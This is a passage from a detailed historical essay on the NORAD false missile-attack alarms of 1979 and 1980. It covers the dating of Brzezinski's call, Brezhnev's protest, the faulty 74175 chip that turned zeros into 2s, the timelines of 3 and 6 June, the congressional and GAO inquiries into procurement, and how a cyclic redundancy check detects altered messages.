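This can't have happened during the alarm of 9 November. Forden puts the start of that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. He does not name a time zone, but if he meant Colorado time, it was almost 11 in Washington. Either way, Brzezinski would have been awake for hours. Some writers have dealt with the problem by changing the time of the alarm. UPI (2019) has analysts at NORAD looking at the missiles at 3 a.m. Others have changed the date of the telephone call. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates it to 9 November 1979, while Kimball's article, whose opening is otherwise almost identical, dates it to 3 June 1980.

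Two other alarms in these months happened at about the right hour.

| | Time in Washington | Missiles reported |
|---|---|---|
| Brzezinski's story | 3 a.m. | 250, then 2,200 |
| 3 October 1979 | 4 a.m. | 1 |
| 9 November 1979 | about 9 or 11 a.m. | about 1,400 |
| 3 June 1980 | 2:26 a.m. | 2, then 200 |

The June 1980 alarm fits the story best. It happened in the middle of the night, the number of missiles reported rose while officers watched, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines. The figure of 2,200 also seems to fit June better than November, because the chip that failed in June put twos in place of zeros, as Hart and Goldwater explained, and could have turned a row of zeros into 2,200. The "exercise tapes" in Gates's version caused the November alarm, but Brzezinski or Gates could have added that detail from the more famous alarm when telling the story years later.

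Odom's notes make even the June date uncertain. He certainly took part in that night's conference. The National Security Archive quotes a note in which he wrote "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". If he sent it to Brzezinski, as he did most of his notes on false alarms, it would be an odd thing to write to a man he had telephoned three times that night. The White House memorandum of 6 June, which compared that afternoon's alarm with the one three days earlier, does not mention a call to Brzezinski.

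The October alarm involved only one missile, and Brzezinski was not on the line. But Odom took a call in the early hours and sent Brzezinski an account of it the same day. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) gives this episode the prominence that the Archive's 2012 account gave Brzezinski's call. Brzezinski may have combined Odom's experience in October with what he learned about the later alarms.

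Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call about Soviet missiles one night, most likely on 3 June 1980. But the only source for the details is a second-hand account from 1996, which the documents written at the time don't support.

The date of Brzezinski's call matters for judging what officials told the public in November. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) gives the opening of a newspaper report in which Pentagon officials called the alert too doubtful to justify telling senior leaders. The National Security Archive suggested in 2012 that officials had hidden the call from the reporters, but they had no call to hide if it came on another night. Hart's questions at NORAD also support the officials' account, since he asked why nobody had informed Carter and Brown at the time.

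### Brezhnev's protest and the American reply

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, believed the newspaper reports. On 13 November his ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message for Carter. Vance (1979) reported the visit that evening and attached the text. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially disturbed by reports that neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense had known about it, because this meant the world could come to the edge of disaster without its leaders' knowledge. He said such errors had to be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He also argued that, even if a computer was at fault, people had made the decisions.

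American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. NATO ministers were due to decide in December whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the message was the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign" against that decision. He cited a commentary by TASS, the Soviet news agency, that made the same points as the private message. He wanted a sharp reply.

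Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, told Odom that he saw no need to reply. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside this. In an internal State Department (1979) memorandum of 16 November, Shulman wrote that he thought the United States would be just as worried to learn of a similar alarm in the Soviet Union. He said false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also noted that the procedures did not require anyone to notify the Secretary of State of an all-out attack. He called the draft reply "gratuitously snotty" and offered a milder one, which described Brezhnev's concern as understandable.

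Brezhnev's message raised a fair question, although publishing the same complaint through TASS also served as propaganda for Soviet policy in Europe, as Odom suspected. American aircraft had taken off because of a computer fault that NORAD could not explain, and Soviet officers had good reason to worry about how the United States might react to the next fault.

According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the sharper version of the reply by mistake, then did not want to reopen the matter. Robert Barry, a fairly junior State Department official, delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". Later that month the embassy answered that the reply was not satisfactory, and that Moscow had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern" and not to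 start an argument.

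## The failed chip, May and June 1980

On three days between 28 May and 6 June 1980, NORAD sent false missile counts to the other command posts. After the November alarm, Harold Brown had assured Carter that new controls on test equipment would prevent another. Those controls could not have stopped these alarms, because no test data had entered the system. The false numbers came from the multiplexer, the device that formatted outgoing warnings as messages. The sensors had detected no attack, and NORAD's main computer had not reported one.

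### A line check in the form of an attack report

Hart and Goldwater found that the filler messages NORAD used to check its lines had the same format as a report of a real attack. NORAD sent these messages to SAC, the two military command centers and Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. Each message had spaces for the number of ICBMs and SLBMs launched, and the multiplexer normally filled those spaces with zeros.

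NORAD's routine message used the same format as a real attack report, so a line that delivered it correctly would probably deliver a real warning too. But only a few digits distinguished the routine message from a report of a massive attack. A wrong character in an ordinary test pattern would have garbled the pattern, whereas a wrong digit in this message still left a readable attack report, which the equipment at the other end displayed.

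GAO attributed the false alarms to insufficient software checks of outgoing messages as well as to the faulty component. No program tracked a message through its preparation to check that what left the mountain matched what had gone in.

NORAD's staff could not see the error either. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum dated 7 June, Brown told Carter that warning data reached NORAD's own screens by another route. An officer at SAC who saw 200 missiles and telephoned NORAD would therefore reach someone whose screen showed none, and who could find out what NORAD was sending to SAC only by asking SAC.

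The fault put 2s in place of some of the zeros. Suppose that the space for SLBMs has three digits. When there is nothing to report, the multiplexer should send

000

If a 2 appears in the last place, the message becomes

002

and the screen at SAC shows two missiles. If the 2 appears in the first place of a later message, that message becomes

200

and the screen shows two hundred. The National Security Archive gives the same numbers to explain what SAC's officers saw on 3 June. Only one digit was wrong each time, but the attack seemed to have grown a hundredfold.

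If every combination of 0s and 2s was equally likely, slightly more than half of the false numbers would have been large enough to look like a mass attack. In a three-digit space, four of the seven possible false numbers are 200 or more. In a four-digit space, eight of the fifteen are 2,000 or more.

The wrong digit may have been a 2 because the chip got a single bit wrong, though the official accounts don't explain it. The senators identified the chip as a 74175, a standard circuit that stores four binary digits, or bits. Computers commonly represent a decimal digit with four bits, in which 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. If every digit of every message passed through this chip, a brief failure would have affected whichever digit was in it at the time. This would fit the senators' finding that the 2s appeared at random command posts and in random positions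 within the message.

### Six seconds on 28 May

The first false numbers appeared on 28 May. SAC's warning display showed 2,020 missiles, labelled as a BMEWS detection, for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the ANMCC showed 9,000 for about as long. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a talking paper for NORAD's operations staff, records that the screens at NORAD and the NMCC showed nothing.

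Nobody alerted any forces, because the numbers disappeared too quickly. NORAD started a technical investigation but had not found the fault when the numbers came back six days later. Outsiders did not learn of the May incident until the National Security Archive published an account in 2012. The fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, about the alarm two days earlier, did not mention the May incident and compared the new alarm only with the one in November.

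### The half-hour on 3 June

The senators' report, Brown's memorandum and Budura's paper are the three official accounts of 3 June detailed enough to compare. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, combined them into a single timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), but could not identify the time zone Budura used. Budura's paper gives the start of the alarm as 5:25, while the senators' report gives it as about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which was 6:26 Greenwich time. Budura probably used Greenwich time and got the hour wrong, since his times for 6 June are roughly right in Greenwich time. His minutes closely match the intervals in Brown's memorandum. The times below, like Podvig's, combine Budura's minutes with the Washington hour.

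Only Budura recorded an earlier event, at 2:21, when the NMCC's display showed missiles that did not threaten North America. The display cleared within seconds. The main alarm began at 2:25, when SAC's screen showed two SLBMs heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, the screen showed 200.

According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff then telephoned NORAD, whose officers said they had no sign of an SLBM launch. Podvig noticed that no other account mentions the call. But Budura recorded that NORAD reported "all clear" at 2:28, which may have been the same exchange.

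At 2:27, before the question was settled, the duty controller at SAC sounded the klaxon, and the alert crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. They included the crews of bombers, tankers and aircraft from which SAC could control its forces after an attack. Brown (1980) explained the haste in *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to Carter on 13 June. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air so that missiles could not destroy them on their runways. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, so SAC had to prepare them at any sign of missiles, however doubtful.

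After a short time SAC's display cleared. SAC's commander in chief ordered the crews to turn off their engines but stay in the aircraft, according to a Defense Department fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated on 5 June. Podvig thinks this order may be the change of posture that Budura listed at 2:29. Brown left the order out of his memorandum of 7 June, in which the alert continues until the end. The engines probably ran for only a few minutes, but someone who read only Brown's memorandum could conclude that they ran for half an hour.

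At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs, again labelled as BMEWS detections. SAC had no direct line from BMEWS to check this, but it could see that the satellites had detected no launches.

The NMCC's display remained clear until 2:37, when it showed 200 SLBMs. Its duty officer convened a missile display conference at 2:39. Shortly afterwards, the display showed 220 ICBMs that had already landed, which was implausible because officers in the Pentagon would almost certainly have known about a real attack of that size without the display.

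According to Budura, NORAD judged the information false at 2:40. The false indications continued until 2:43, and NORAD turned off its output to the other posts for a few minutes. At 2:49, the NMCC's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference.

It is unclear why the duty officer moved to the higher conference after the numbers had stopped and NORAD had called them false. Hart and Goldwater wrote that he used it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig found this explanation "way too generous". Brown wrote in the Department of Defense memorandum that the change came after the display of 220 missiles, and that somebody then asked NORAD for an assessment. Perhaps NORAD had given its opinion informally at 2:40 and the duty officer wanted a formal one. NORAD formally answered "no" at 2:54. At 2:53, the Atlantic commander's headquarters had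 mistakenly reported signs of SLBMs. Nobody has explained that report, and Podvig could not trace it to any sensor or command post.

The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first number appeared at SAC. SAC ended its alert a minute later, and the crews returned to their barracks.

In a State Department memorandum, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) gave a much shorter time, telling the Secretary of State that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. That can't be right for the whole incident on 3 June. He probably mistook the time officers needed to recognise the error for the length of the alarm, since Brown told Carter a few days later that they had recognised it in two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater, who relied on interviews with Air Force personnel, wrote only that it had taken "minutes".

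### The two command aircraft

When the call was moved up to a threat assessment conference, the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post, Blue Eagle, for take-off, as was routine for such a conference. The aircraft then took off. In a memorandum to Carter, Brown explained that the Pacific Command had launched it because the conference had been convened. The National Security Archive called the reasons for the launch mysterious in 2012, but the version of the memorandum then available was heavily censored. A fuller version includes Brown's explanation.

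The accounts disagree about whether the aircraft left before or after NORAD formally reported that there was no threat. Budura listed its launch at 2:51, three minutes before that report. The senators wrote that it took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. The crew took about seven minutes to get into the air. If they started when the conference began at 2:49, they would have left the ground at about 2:56, which supports the senators' account. Budura's 2:51 may be when the crew received the order. The aircraft stayed up for several hours after the alarm ended.

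The National Emergency Airborne Command Post did not take off this time. According to the fact sheet Brzezinski sent out, the plane's crew heard of a possible attack by large numbers of SLBMs and taxied into position. By then the SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to stay where they were.

Podvig put this episode in the first few minutes, at about the time SAC's display cleared. It more likely came later, because the fact sheet refers to the NMCC's screens, which by Brown's account showed no SLBMs before 2:37. The earlier time is still possible, since the crew could have received its first warning from SAC.

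### The repeat on 6 June

NORAD's engineers now had an intermittent fault that they could not see on their own screens. They studied recordings of the data, added what Budura called a "software trap", and returned the computers to their 3 June configuration. Hart and Goldwater explained that NORAD hoped to reproduce the error and so find the equipment responsible.

The software trap was supposed to detect a repeat of the fault and interrupt the transmission before false data reached the other posts, but it failed. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later, the NMCC's display showed six missiles and the ANMCC's showed 2,020.

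Brown told Carter that the change to the program had not identified the error immediately, but he did not explain why. The trap may have checked the message before the failing chip handled it, when the message would have contained only zeros. After the June alarms, NORAD added programs that followed a message throughout its preparation, so the engineers may have reached the same conclusion.

The senators described the second alarm as a successful reproduction of the fault. Brown did not tell Carter that NORAD had been trying to reproduce it, and Podvig left open whether the attempt caused the alarm or the fault returned by chance. These explanations are hard to separate because the engineers could recreate the conditions of 3 June but then had to wait for the intermittent fault to recur. They did this on equipment that was still connected to the other command posts. The separate test facility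 that NORAD had wanted did not begin operating until 29 September.

SAC's crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater gave 3:38 p.m. as the time of the first false display, while Budura gave the equivalent of 3:49. Neither account explains the difference. The intervals are more consistent, and by Budura's clock the afternoon went as follows:

- **3:49.** False ICBMs appeared at SAC.
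- **3:51.** SAC sounded its klaxon, and the NMCC convened a missile display conference.
- **3:52:30.** NORAD formally reported "no".
- **3:53.** The conference ended.
- **4:03.** The last false indications appeared.

Brown wrote that SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display, which would have been about 4:06. The crews had already turned off their engines but stayed in the aircraft. SAC therefore kept them waiting until shortly after the numbers stopped, although NORAD had rejected the warning more than ten minutes earlier.

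On 6 June, NORAD gave its formal "no" three and a half minutes after the first display, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June. This was probably in part because the command centers had kept a secure telephone connection open since the first alarm so that officers could correct a false display at once. The officers had also seen the same kind of error three days before. White House staff learned that afternoon that the President's airborne command post had not moved. Podvig applied this statement to 3 June and concluded that it conflicted with the report that the aircraft had taxied, but the memorandum containing the statement was about 6 June. Blue Eagle also stayed on the ground that day.

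After the second alarm, NORAD switched to its Mission Essential Backup Unit, a standby computer with different hardware and software. The switch took the suspect multiplexer out of use, but it also left NORAD without some of the displays that helped its officers assess an attack in detail.

### Tracing the fault to one chip

After the first June alarm, Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the numbers on the displays. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, replied that the systems were connected, but that the connection had apparently not made them behave the same way. He had no answer about the numbers. The "mysteries in this incident", together with earlier ones, had worried the Defense Department enough for William Perry to lead a panel of experts in a review of the whole system.

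By 7 June the investigators had narrowed the source to one piece of equipment. NORAD's computer system had two channels, each with its own minicomputer to prepare outgoing messages. Brown reported that all three incidents had occurred while channel B was in operation, and that its minicomputer had put the 2s into the messages. Some official accounts call this minicomputer a multiplexer or a communications processor. Budura identified the source more precisely as a bad chip on a transmitter interface board.

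Budura listed three features the incidents shared, which were good evidence of a common cause. NORAD's computers were in the same configuration each time, the command posts displayed different numbers at different times, and large counts appeared suddenly. A real attack would have produced similar counts everywhere, and a fault in the main computer would probably have affected NORAD's screens too. Both observations suggest that the error arose after the data left the main computer.

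Identifying the chip took longer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts*, a progress report of 14 June 1980, describes how a task force under Bob Evans reviewed the computers at NORAD on 11 and 12 June. The government still withholds part of the report, but the National Security Archive's summary mentions a "suspect integrated circuit" and adds that the task force was not completely certain. A few days later the Pentagon told reporters that a 46-cent chip had failed. Podvig gives the price as 47 cents.

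Engineers then had to decide whether the chip itself had failed. They had found silver tarnish on its pins, the metal legs that connect it to the circuit board through a socket. Tarnish can cause a poor electrical contact, which may come and go, as this fault did. If tarnish was the cause, the chip might have been sound, and every other chip with the same kind of pins would have been suspect.

Four groups examined whether tarnish had contributed to the failure, and all four concluded that it had not. Texas Instruments studied the chip, and Hauser Labs in Boulder, Colorado, studied the chip together with its socket and circuit board. The Air Force Academy's chemical laboratories did a separate analysis, as did Ford Aerospace with help from NORAD's engineers. Hart and Goldwater listed the groups' conclusions in an appendix, but it does not include their measurements or reasoning, so readers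 cannot use it to check the findings.

Ford Aerospace also concluded that the 74175 chip had caused the June alarms. The company had an interest in the outcome, because it had helped to develop the communications software whose weak checks GAO later criticised. Blaming a failed chip suited the company better than blaming a design that allowed such a failure to produce false warnings of a nuclear attack. But this is no reason to doubt the chip finding, which fits the pattern of the false numbers well.

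The same appendix mentions another repair, in which engineers rewired the distribution of power from the 5-volt and 12-volt supplies in part of the communications segment. This could have mattered because chips of the 74175's type run on 5 volts, and an unsteady supply can make a healthy one store the wrong bit. The senators did not connect this work with the false alarms, and the rewired supplies may not have fed the multiplexer.

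On 12 July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again ...". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive pointed out that Brown's statement seems to conflict with the senators' statement that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June, and suggested that later attempts may have failed.

That is probably right. On 6 June the chip was still part of a working system, with its usual power, temperature and flow of data. By July the engineers were testing a suspected circuit, perhaps after removing it from the equipment, and an intermittent fault often disappears when the conditions change. The senators' appendix calls the chip "intermittent". The evidence that the chip was at fault is therefore its position in the equipment, the three similar failures and the form of the false numbers. Nobody seems to have shown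 the chip failing on a test bench. The evidence is weaker than the Pentagon's story of the 46-cent chip suggested, but much stronger than the evidence for NORAD's explanation of the November alarm.

### The six and the nine thousand

Most of the numbers on the displays contain only zeros and 2s, as the explanation requires. Two of them do not.

| Date | Command post | Missiles displayed |
|---|---|---|
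| 28 May | SAC | 2,020 |
| 28 May | ANMCC | **9,000** |
| 3 June | SAC | 2, then 200, then 2,020 |
| 3 June | NMCC | 200, then 220 |
| 6 June | SAC | 2,000 |
| 6 June | NMCC | **6** |
| 6 June | ANMCC | 2,020 |

All these counts come from Brown's memorandum of 7 June. Podvig noticed that random 2s cannot account for the 6 or the 9,000, and the official reports do not discuss either number.

The 6 is easier to explain. In four bits, 2 is 0010 and 6 is 0110, so a chip that sometimes stored two wrong bits instead of one could have produced it. Alternatively, the NMCC's display might have added up several spaces in the message, and three 2s would total 6.

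The 9,000 is harder to explain. Nine is 1001 in binary, so two bits would have to be wrong, and neither is the bit that turns 0 into 2. If enough of a four-bit chip failed, it could in principle produce any digit, but then other wrong digits should have appeared more often. Someone may have misread or misreported the number, since it was on the screen for only about six seconds and Brown's memorandum is the only detailed source for it. There could also have been a second fault on 28 May. The investigators may have considered these possibilities in analyses that remain classified, but in public they described a chip that produced 2s.

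## What Congress and its auditors found

The bad chip caused most of the false numbers of June 1980, but it doesn't explain why NORAD's equipment sent those numbers out of the mountain, or why engineers had been testing software on live warning computers seven months earlier. Between 1980 and 1985, two senators, Congress's auditors at GAO and a House committee examined how the Air Force had bought, built and managed the system. The main dispute was over the federal rules for buying computers.

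### The senators' inquiry

On 20 June 1980, two weeks after the last alarm, John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. Hart visited NORAD and the NMCC. Committee staff went to SAC's headquarters and talked to officials of the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force. The senators did no engineering analysis of their own and relied on briefings and contractors' studies for their explanation of the chip. They issued classified and public versions of their report on 9 October.

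Hart and Goldwater thought the system as a whole had worked in June, because people had caught the machine's error. They worried more about how the Air Force ran it. SAC managed the sensors, a second command managed the communications and electronics, and a third developed new equipment. The NORAD commander had to use all this equipment to judge whether an attack was under way, but managed little beyond the command post. This arrangement had developed while the Air Force was cutting its defences against bombers, partly because Congress wanted smaller headquarters. The senators found no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms, but they recommended putting the equipment under one commander. They also wanted the officer who judged whether an attack was real to remain separate from the one who responded to it, though they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question.

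The senators were harsher about purchasing. Under the Brooks Act of 1965, a military computer needed three approvals. The service approved the requirement, the White House budget office approved the money, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods for the whole federal government, approved the purchase. The first approval usually took six to nine months, and GSA's took about as long. Buying and installing the equipment then took one to five years. The senators estimated that a typical improvement to the warning system took five to seven years, and that most of the equipment was out of date before anyone used it. They complained that the Air Force had to buy missile-warning computers by the same procedures as payroll computers.

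The senators' best example of faster procurement was the test facility that NORAD obtained after the November 1979 alarm. Officials approved it in less than two months, when approval would normally have taken 12 to 18. The senators recommended exempting missile-warning computers from GSA's normal procedures. They blamed the June alarms on the chip rather than on those procedures, which they criticised for keeping old equipment in service.

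### GAO's reply

On 16 December 1980, Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, wrote to GAO that a Senate report had "alluded to" computer purchasing as one of the primary causes of the failures, and asked for a review. He had misread the report. Brooks had reason to be sensitive about the subject, since he had sponsored the Brooks Act, the 1965 law on federal computer purchasing.

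GAO had little time. Its auditors worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters, reused material from three earlier reviews, and sent the command written questions. At Brooks's request, they did not seek official comments from the Defense Department, but they discussed the findings with its officials. In its May 1981 report, GAO said it had found no documents linking the purchasing rules to the false alarms or to the long delays in building the 427M system.

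The finding about the alarms is convincing. GAO attributed them to faulty operating procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. No purchasing rule had required NORAD to use those procedures or omit those checks. NORAD did lack a separate test computer in 1979, but that was because it did not have the money, as its officers had told Hart.

The delays need a closer look. The 427M was supposed to reach its first full operating standard in 1976, and by 1981 the date had slipped to November of that year. GAO compared the project with NORAD's own figures for a typical competitive purchase:

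| Stage | Typical system (months) | 427M (months) |
|---|---|---|
| From stating the requirement to awarding the contract | 34 | 34 |
| Preparing the site and delivering equipment | 12 | 26 |
| Converting the software | 12 | 69 |
| Testing | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 64 | 155 |

The purchase itself took the normal time. All of the 91 extra months came later, and 57 of them went into the software.

GAO gave two main reasons. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use the standard computers of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), which linked American commands around the world. These machines were not designed to process data in real time, as it arrived, so NORAD's programmers had to write more complicated software to compensate. This cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of the command's software effort. The machines also lacked capacity,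 so NORAD put off 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely and tracked most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit by less accurate methods than it had planned.

The other reason was divided management. Eight contractors worked for four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD. The project office was in Massachusetts, and NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, to have it or its manager moved to Colorado. Project management moved in 1975, but the contracts stayed in Massachusetts. Two years later an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the Massachusetts office rejected this. In June 1977 NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that in effect duplicated one the Massachusetts office already had with the same company. NORAD did not control all the contracts until September 1979. The Air Force's Inspector General put the extra cost at $80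 million to $100 million, while GAO's *NORAD's Information Processing Improvement Program* (1978) had put it above $100 million.

These were explanations of the delays, not of the June alarms. The standard Honeywell computers did not produce the false numbers, and better contract management would not have prevented a chip from failing. But the delays probably contributed to the November alarm. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force accepted the 427M in September 1979 knowing it had serious problems. Two months later NORAD was still testing unfinished software on the computers it also used for missile warning. Hartinger wrote in March 1980 that NORAD needed a separate test facility to complete the 427M without affecting the live system. Even a finished system needs some testing, so finishing earlier might not have prevented the alarm, but it would have given NORAD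 fewer reasons to connect test equipment that morning.

GAO's timetable was a weaker answer to the senators' complaint about purchasing. NORAD's typical 64 months is more than five years, within the range Hart and Goldwater gave, so the two sides agreed on how long the process took. But GAO used that time as its standard of comparison, while the senators thought it intolerable. The 427M was also a poor test of the normal rules because, as GAO noted, the order to use standard computers had replaced the usual methods of purchase.

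GAO recommended releasing NORAD from that order, giving it a reliable power supply and supporting its plans to replace the 427M by 1988. It opposed any further special purchasing authority for now. GSA had already granted special permission twice, for the test facility and for replacing the communications computers, and NORAD would need about two more years to decide what the new system had to do. GAO also thought the interim improvements had removed any urgency.

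### The House hearings and the 1982 report

Brooks chaired hearings on 19 and 20 May 1981. On the first day Milton Socolar, GAO's acting head, called NORAD's situation "very close to critical", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told*. Hartinger defended the system and listed the improvements made since the alarms. In a summary of its testimony, GAO blamed poor planning and an attempt to "force-fit" NORAD's needs to one type of equipment, which it said had become the rule in Defense Department computer purchases.

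Pentagon officials thought this criticism was exaggerated. They replied that only five of NORAD's 87 computers belonged to the standard system, according to Hanson's *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, a news report on a draft GAO study of WWMCCS. Other officials answered that those five received the satellite warnings. The number of machines was therefore a poor measure of how much NORAD depended on them.

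On the second day of the hearing, Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research and engineering, brought a duplicate of the failed circuit board (House Committee on Government Operations, *Hearing on the Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD)*, 1981). He told Brooks that the chip and a human error had caused the alarms, and that purchasing had nothing to do with them. He also agreed with GAO that NORAD had been ordered to use the standard computers. DeLauer had been at the Pentagon for only about two and a half months, so he was relying on what others had told him. But his answer about purchasing is somewhat credible, because the department wanted looser purchasing rules and could have used the alarms to argue for them.

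DeLauer and Brooks both thought the purchasing process was too slow. Brooks cited a study for the Defense Department in which a single request to buy computer equipment had needed 135 signatures, and called it "a miserable system". DeLauer's staff later corrected the number to 168, but cautioned that the study had taken only two weeks and that the case might not be typical. Brooks blamed the department's own paperwork, while the department wanted the Secretary of Defense to have full authority over critical computers. GAO had also noticed the layers of regulations, but said a proper study of them was beyond the scope of its review. After the hearings, there was no serious case that purchasing had caused the alarms, and it was still unclear how much of the slowness came from the law and how much from the Pentagon.

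In March 1982 the full committee published its report, *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete*. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'* gives its main conclusions. The committee welcomed the repairs to the immediate causes of the alarms, but thought similar mishaps could happen again because the computers were old, overloaded and badly managed. It urged the Pentagon to replace them and install backup power, since power fluctuations could scramble warning data or shut the system down. It blamed the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force for the slow progress. Congress was also partly responsible, because it had cut funding for backup power from the 1982 budget.

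The committee also asked for quarterly progress reports. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, his testimony as Comptroller General and head of GAO, Bowsher (1985) recalled the Pentagon's reply that this was "a little much for us to do". He could find no sign that it had sent any. The committee's criticism that none of the problems had been corrected, at least as the news agency summarised it, was too sweeping on one point. In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs had released NORAD from the requirement to use standard computers, although the old machines stayed in place.

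### The repairs

NORAD had by then made a series of repairs. As part of this work, the Air Force checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected some wiring errors. NORAD returned the 427M to normal operation on 6 November 1980, five months after the last alarm, once a team of outside experts had unanimously approved the work.

The most expensive repair was a $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs, which addressed the fault of November 1979. Its computers could do the same work as the 427M but had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. GAO concluded that the facility should prevent test data from entering the live system this way again. That is reasonable for tests of NORAD's own software, but the facility would not have stopped the stray test data of March 1980, which came from a radar and a satellite ground station.

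In one of several changes made in response to the June alarms, NORAD stopped checking its lines with attack reports full of zeros and instead used a message that reported only the state of the communications system. A wrong digit could no longer turn the test message into a report of 200 missiles. A small drawback was that NORAD no longer constantly tested the format used for real attack reports.

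NORAD also installed a display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts, so its officers could see the numbers that SAC was asking about. It added alarms that sounded whenever a real missile warning went out, and its commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

SAC changed its procedures so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their bombers. This check would very probably have kept the crews in their barracks on both days in June, since the satellites had reported no launches. It would have been less useful if the only evidence had come from BMEWS, because SAC still received that radar's data through NORAD.

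### How a check value exposes a changed message

NORAD also needed a way to detect messages that the equipment had altered. Hart and Goldwater reported that it had added a cyclic redundancy check, which the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman had helped design and verify. In such a check, the sender calculates a number from the message and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the message or the number changed on the way.

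Division by 7 gives a simple version. Suppose that a message consists of a 1, which identifies its type, followed by three digits for the number of missiles. When there are no missiles, the message is

1000

Since 1000 = 142 × 7 + 6, the remainder is 6. The sender adds this as a check digit:

1000 6

Now suppose that the bad chip changes the first 0 to a 2. SAC receives

1200 6

SAC's computer divides 1200 by 7 and gets a remainder of 3 (1200 = 171 × 7 + 3). This does not match the 6, so the computer can reject the message instead of displaying 200 missiles.

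This check misses a change only if the difference between the two numbers is a multiple of 7. A chip that replaces zeros with 2s can turn 000 into seven false counts: 002, 020, 022, 200, 202, 220 and 222. None is a multiple of 7, so the check would catch them all. But it would miss about one in seven random changes, such as 1000 to 1007.

A cyclic redundancy check is much stronger but works on the same principle. It treats the whole message as a string of binary digits and divides it by a fixed pattern of bits, using arithmetic without carrying, which electronic circuits can do quickly. The check misses an error only if the pattern of altered bits is an exact multiple of the divisor. If a single bit is wrong, that pattern is a 1 followed by some number of zeros, and in this arithmetic no divisor containing two or more 1s divides it exactly. The check therefore catches every single-bit error,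 probably the kind that turned 0 into 2 in June 1980. If the check value is 16 bits long, a common choice, it misses about one in 65,000 random changes.

The sender must calculate the check value before the message reaches the faulty part. If it did so afterwards, it would start from 1200, get a remainder of 3, and transmit

1200 3

SAC would repeat the division, get the same 3, and accept a false report of 200 missiles. The chip that failed in June was on the board that connected the multiplexer's minicomputer to the outgoing line, according to a Pentagon statement that DeLauer submitted to the House Committee on Government Operations. If the check value had been calculated in the minicomputer or earlier, it would have passed through the bad chip with the message, and SAC would have seen that the two no longer matched. A check value added by circuits beyond the chip would have matched the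 false numbers, so SAC would not have detected the error.

The comparison also has to take place after the message has passed the fault, which is why the receiving computer should do it.

This method would not have helped in November 1979, because check values are only used to detect whether a message changed in transit. The test messages reached SAC unaltered, so their check values would have been correct even though there were no missiles.

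### What remained in 1985

On 26 September 1985 Charles Bowsher, the Comptroller General, testified before the same House subcommittee. Brooks had asked for the new review in July 1984 because he doubted the Pentagon's assurances that modernisation would solve the problems. GAO's staff observed operations at all four command posts, studied NORAD's plans and considered how the system would perform under many kinds of attack. Most of the findings were secret, but Bowsher discussed the computers in public, and GAO published an unclassified report on them the following June.

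Some of the old problems were nearly solved. A backup power supply was due for completion in November 1985. Without it, a commercial power failure could shut down the computers for five or six minutes until another source took over. NORAD had also added bypass equipment, so a breakdown in the communications computers could no longer stop the whole system.

Bowsher testified that NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that false events "have not stopped". He gave neither a number nor a list of causes, so his testimony doesn't show whether equipment errors had become more or less common. He did not report another alarm on the scale of the earlier ones.

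The other three command posts used a different computer system from NORAD's, and the two systems could produce different assessments of an attack from the same sensor data. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but five years later had resolved only about half the differences. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) said that the differences might cause momentary confusion about the size of an attack.

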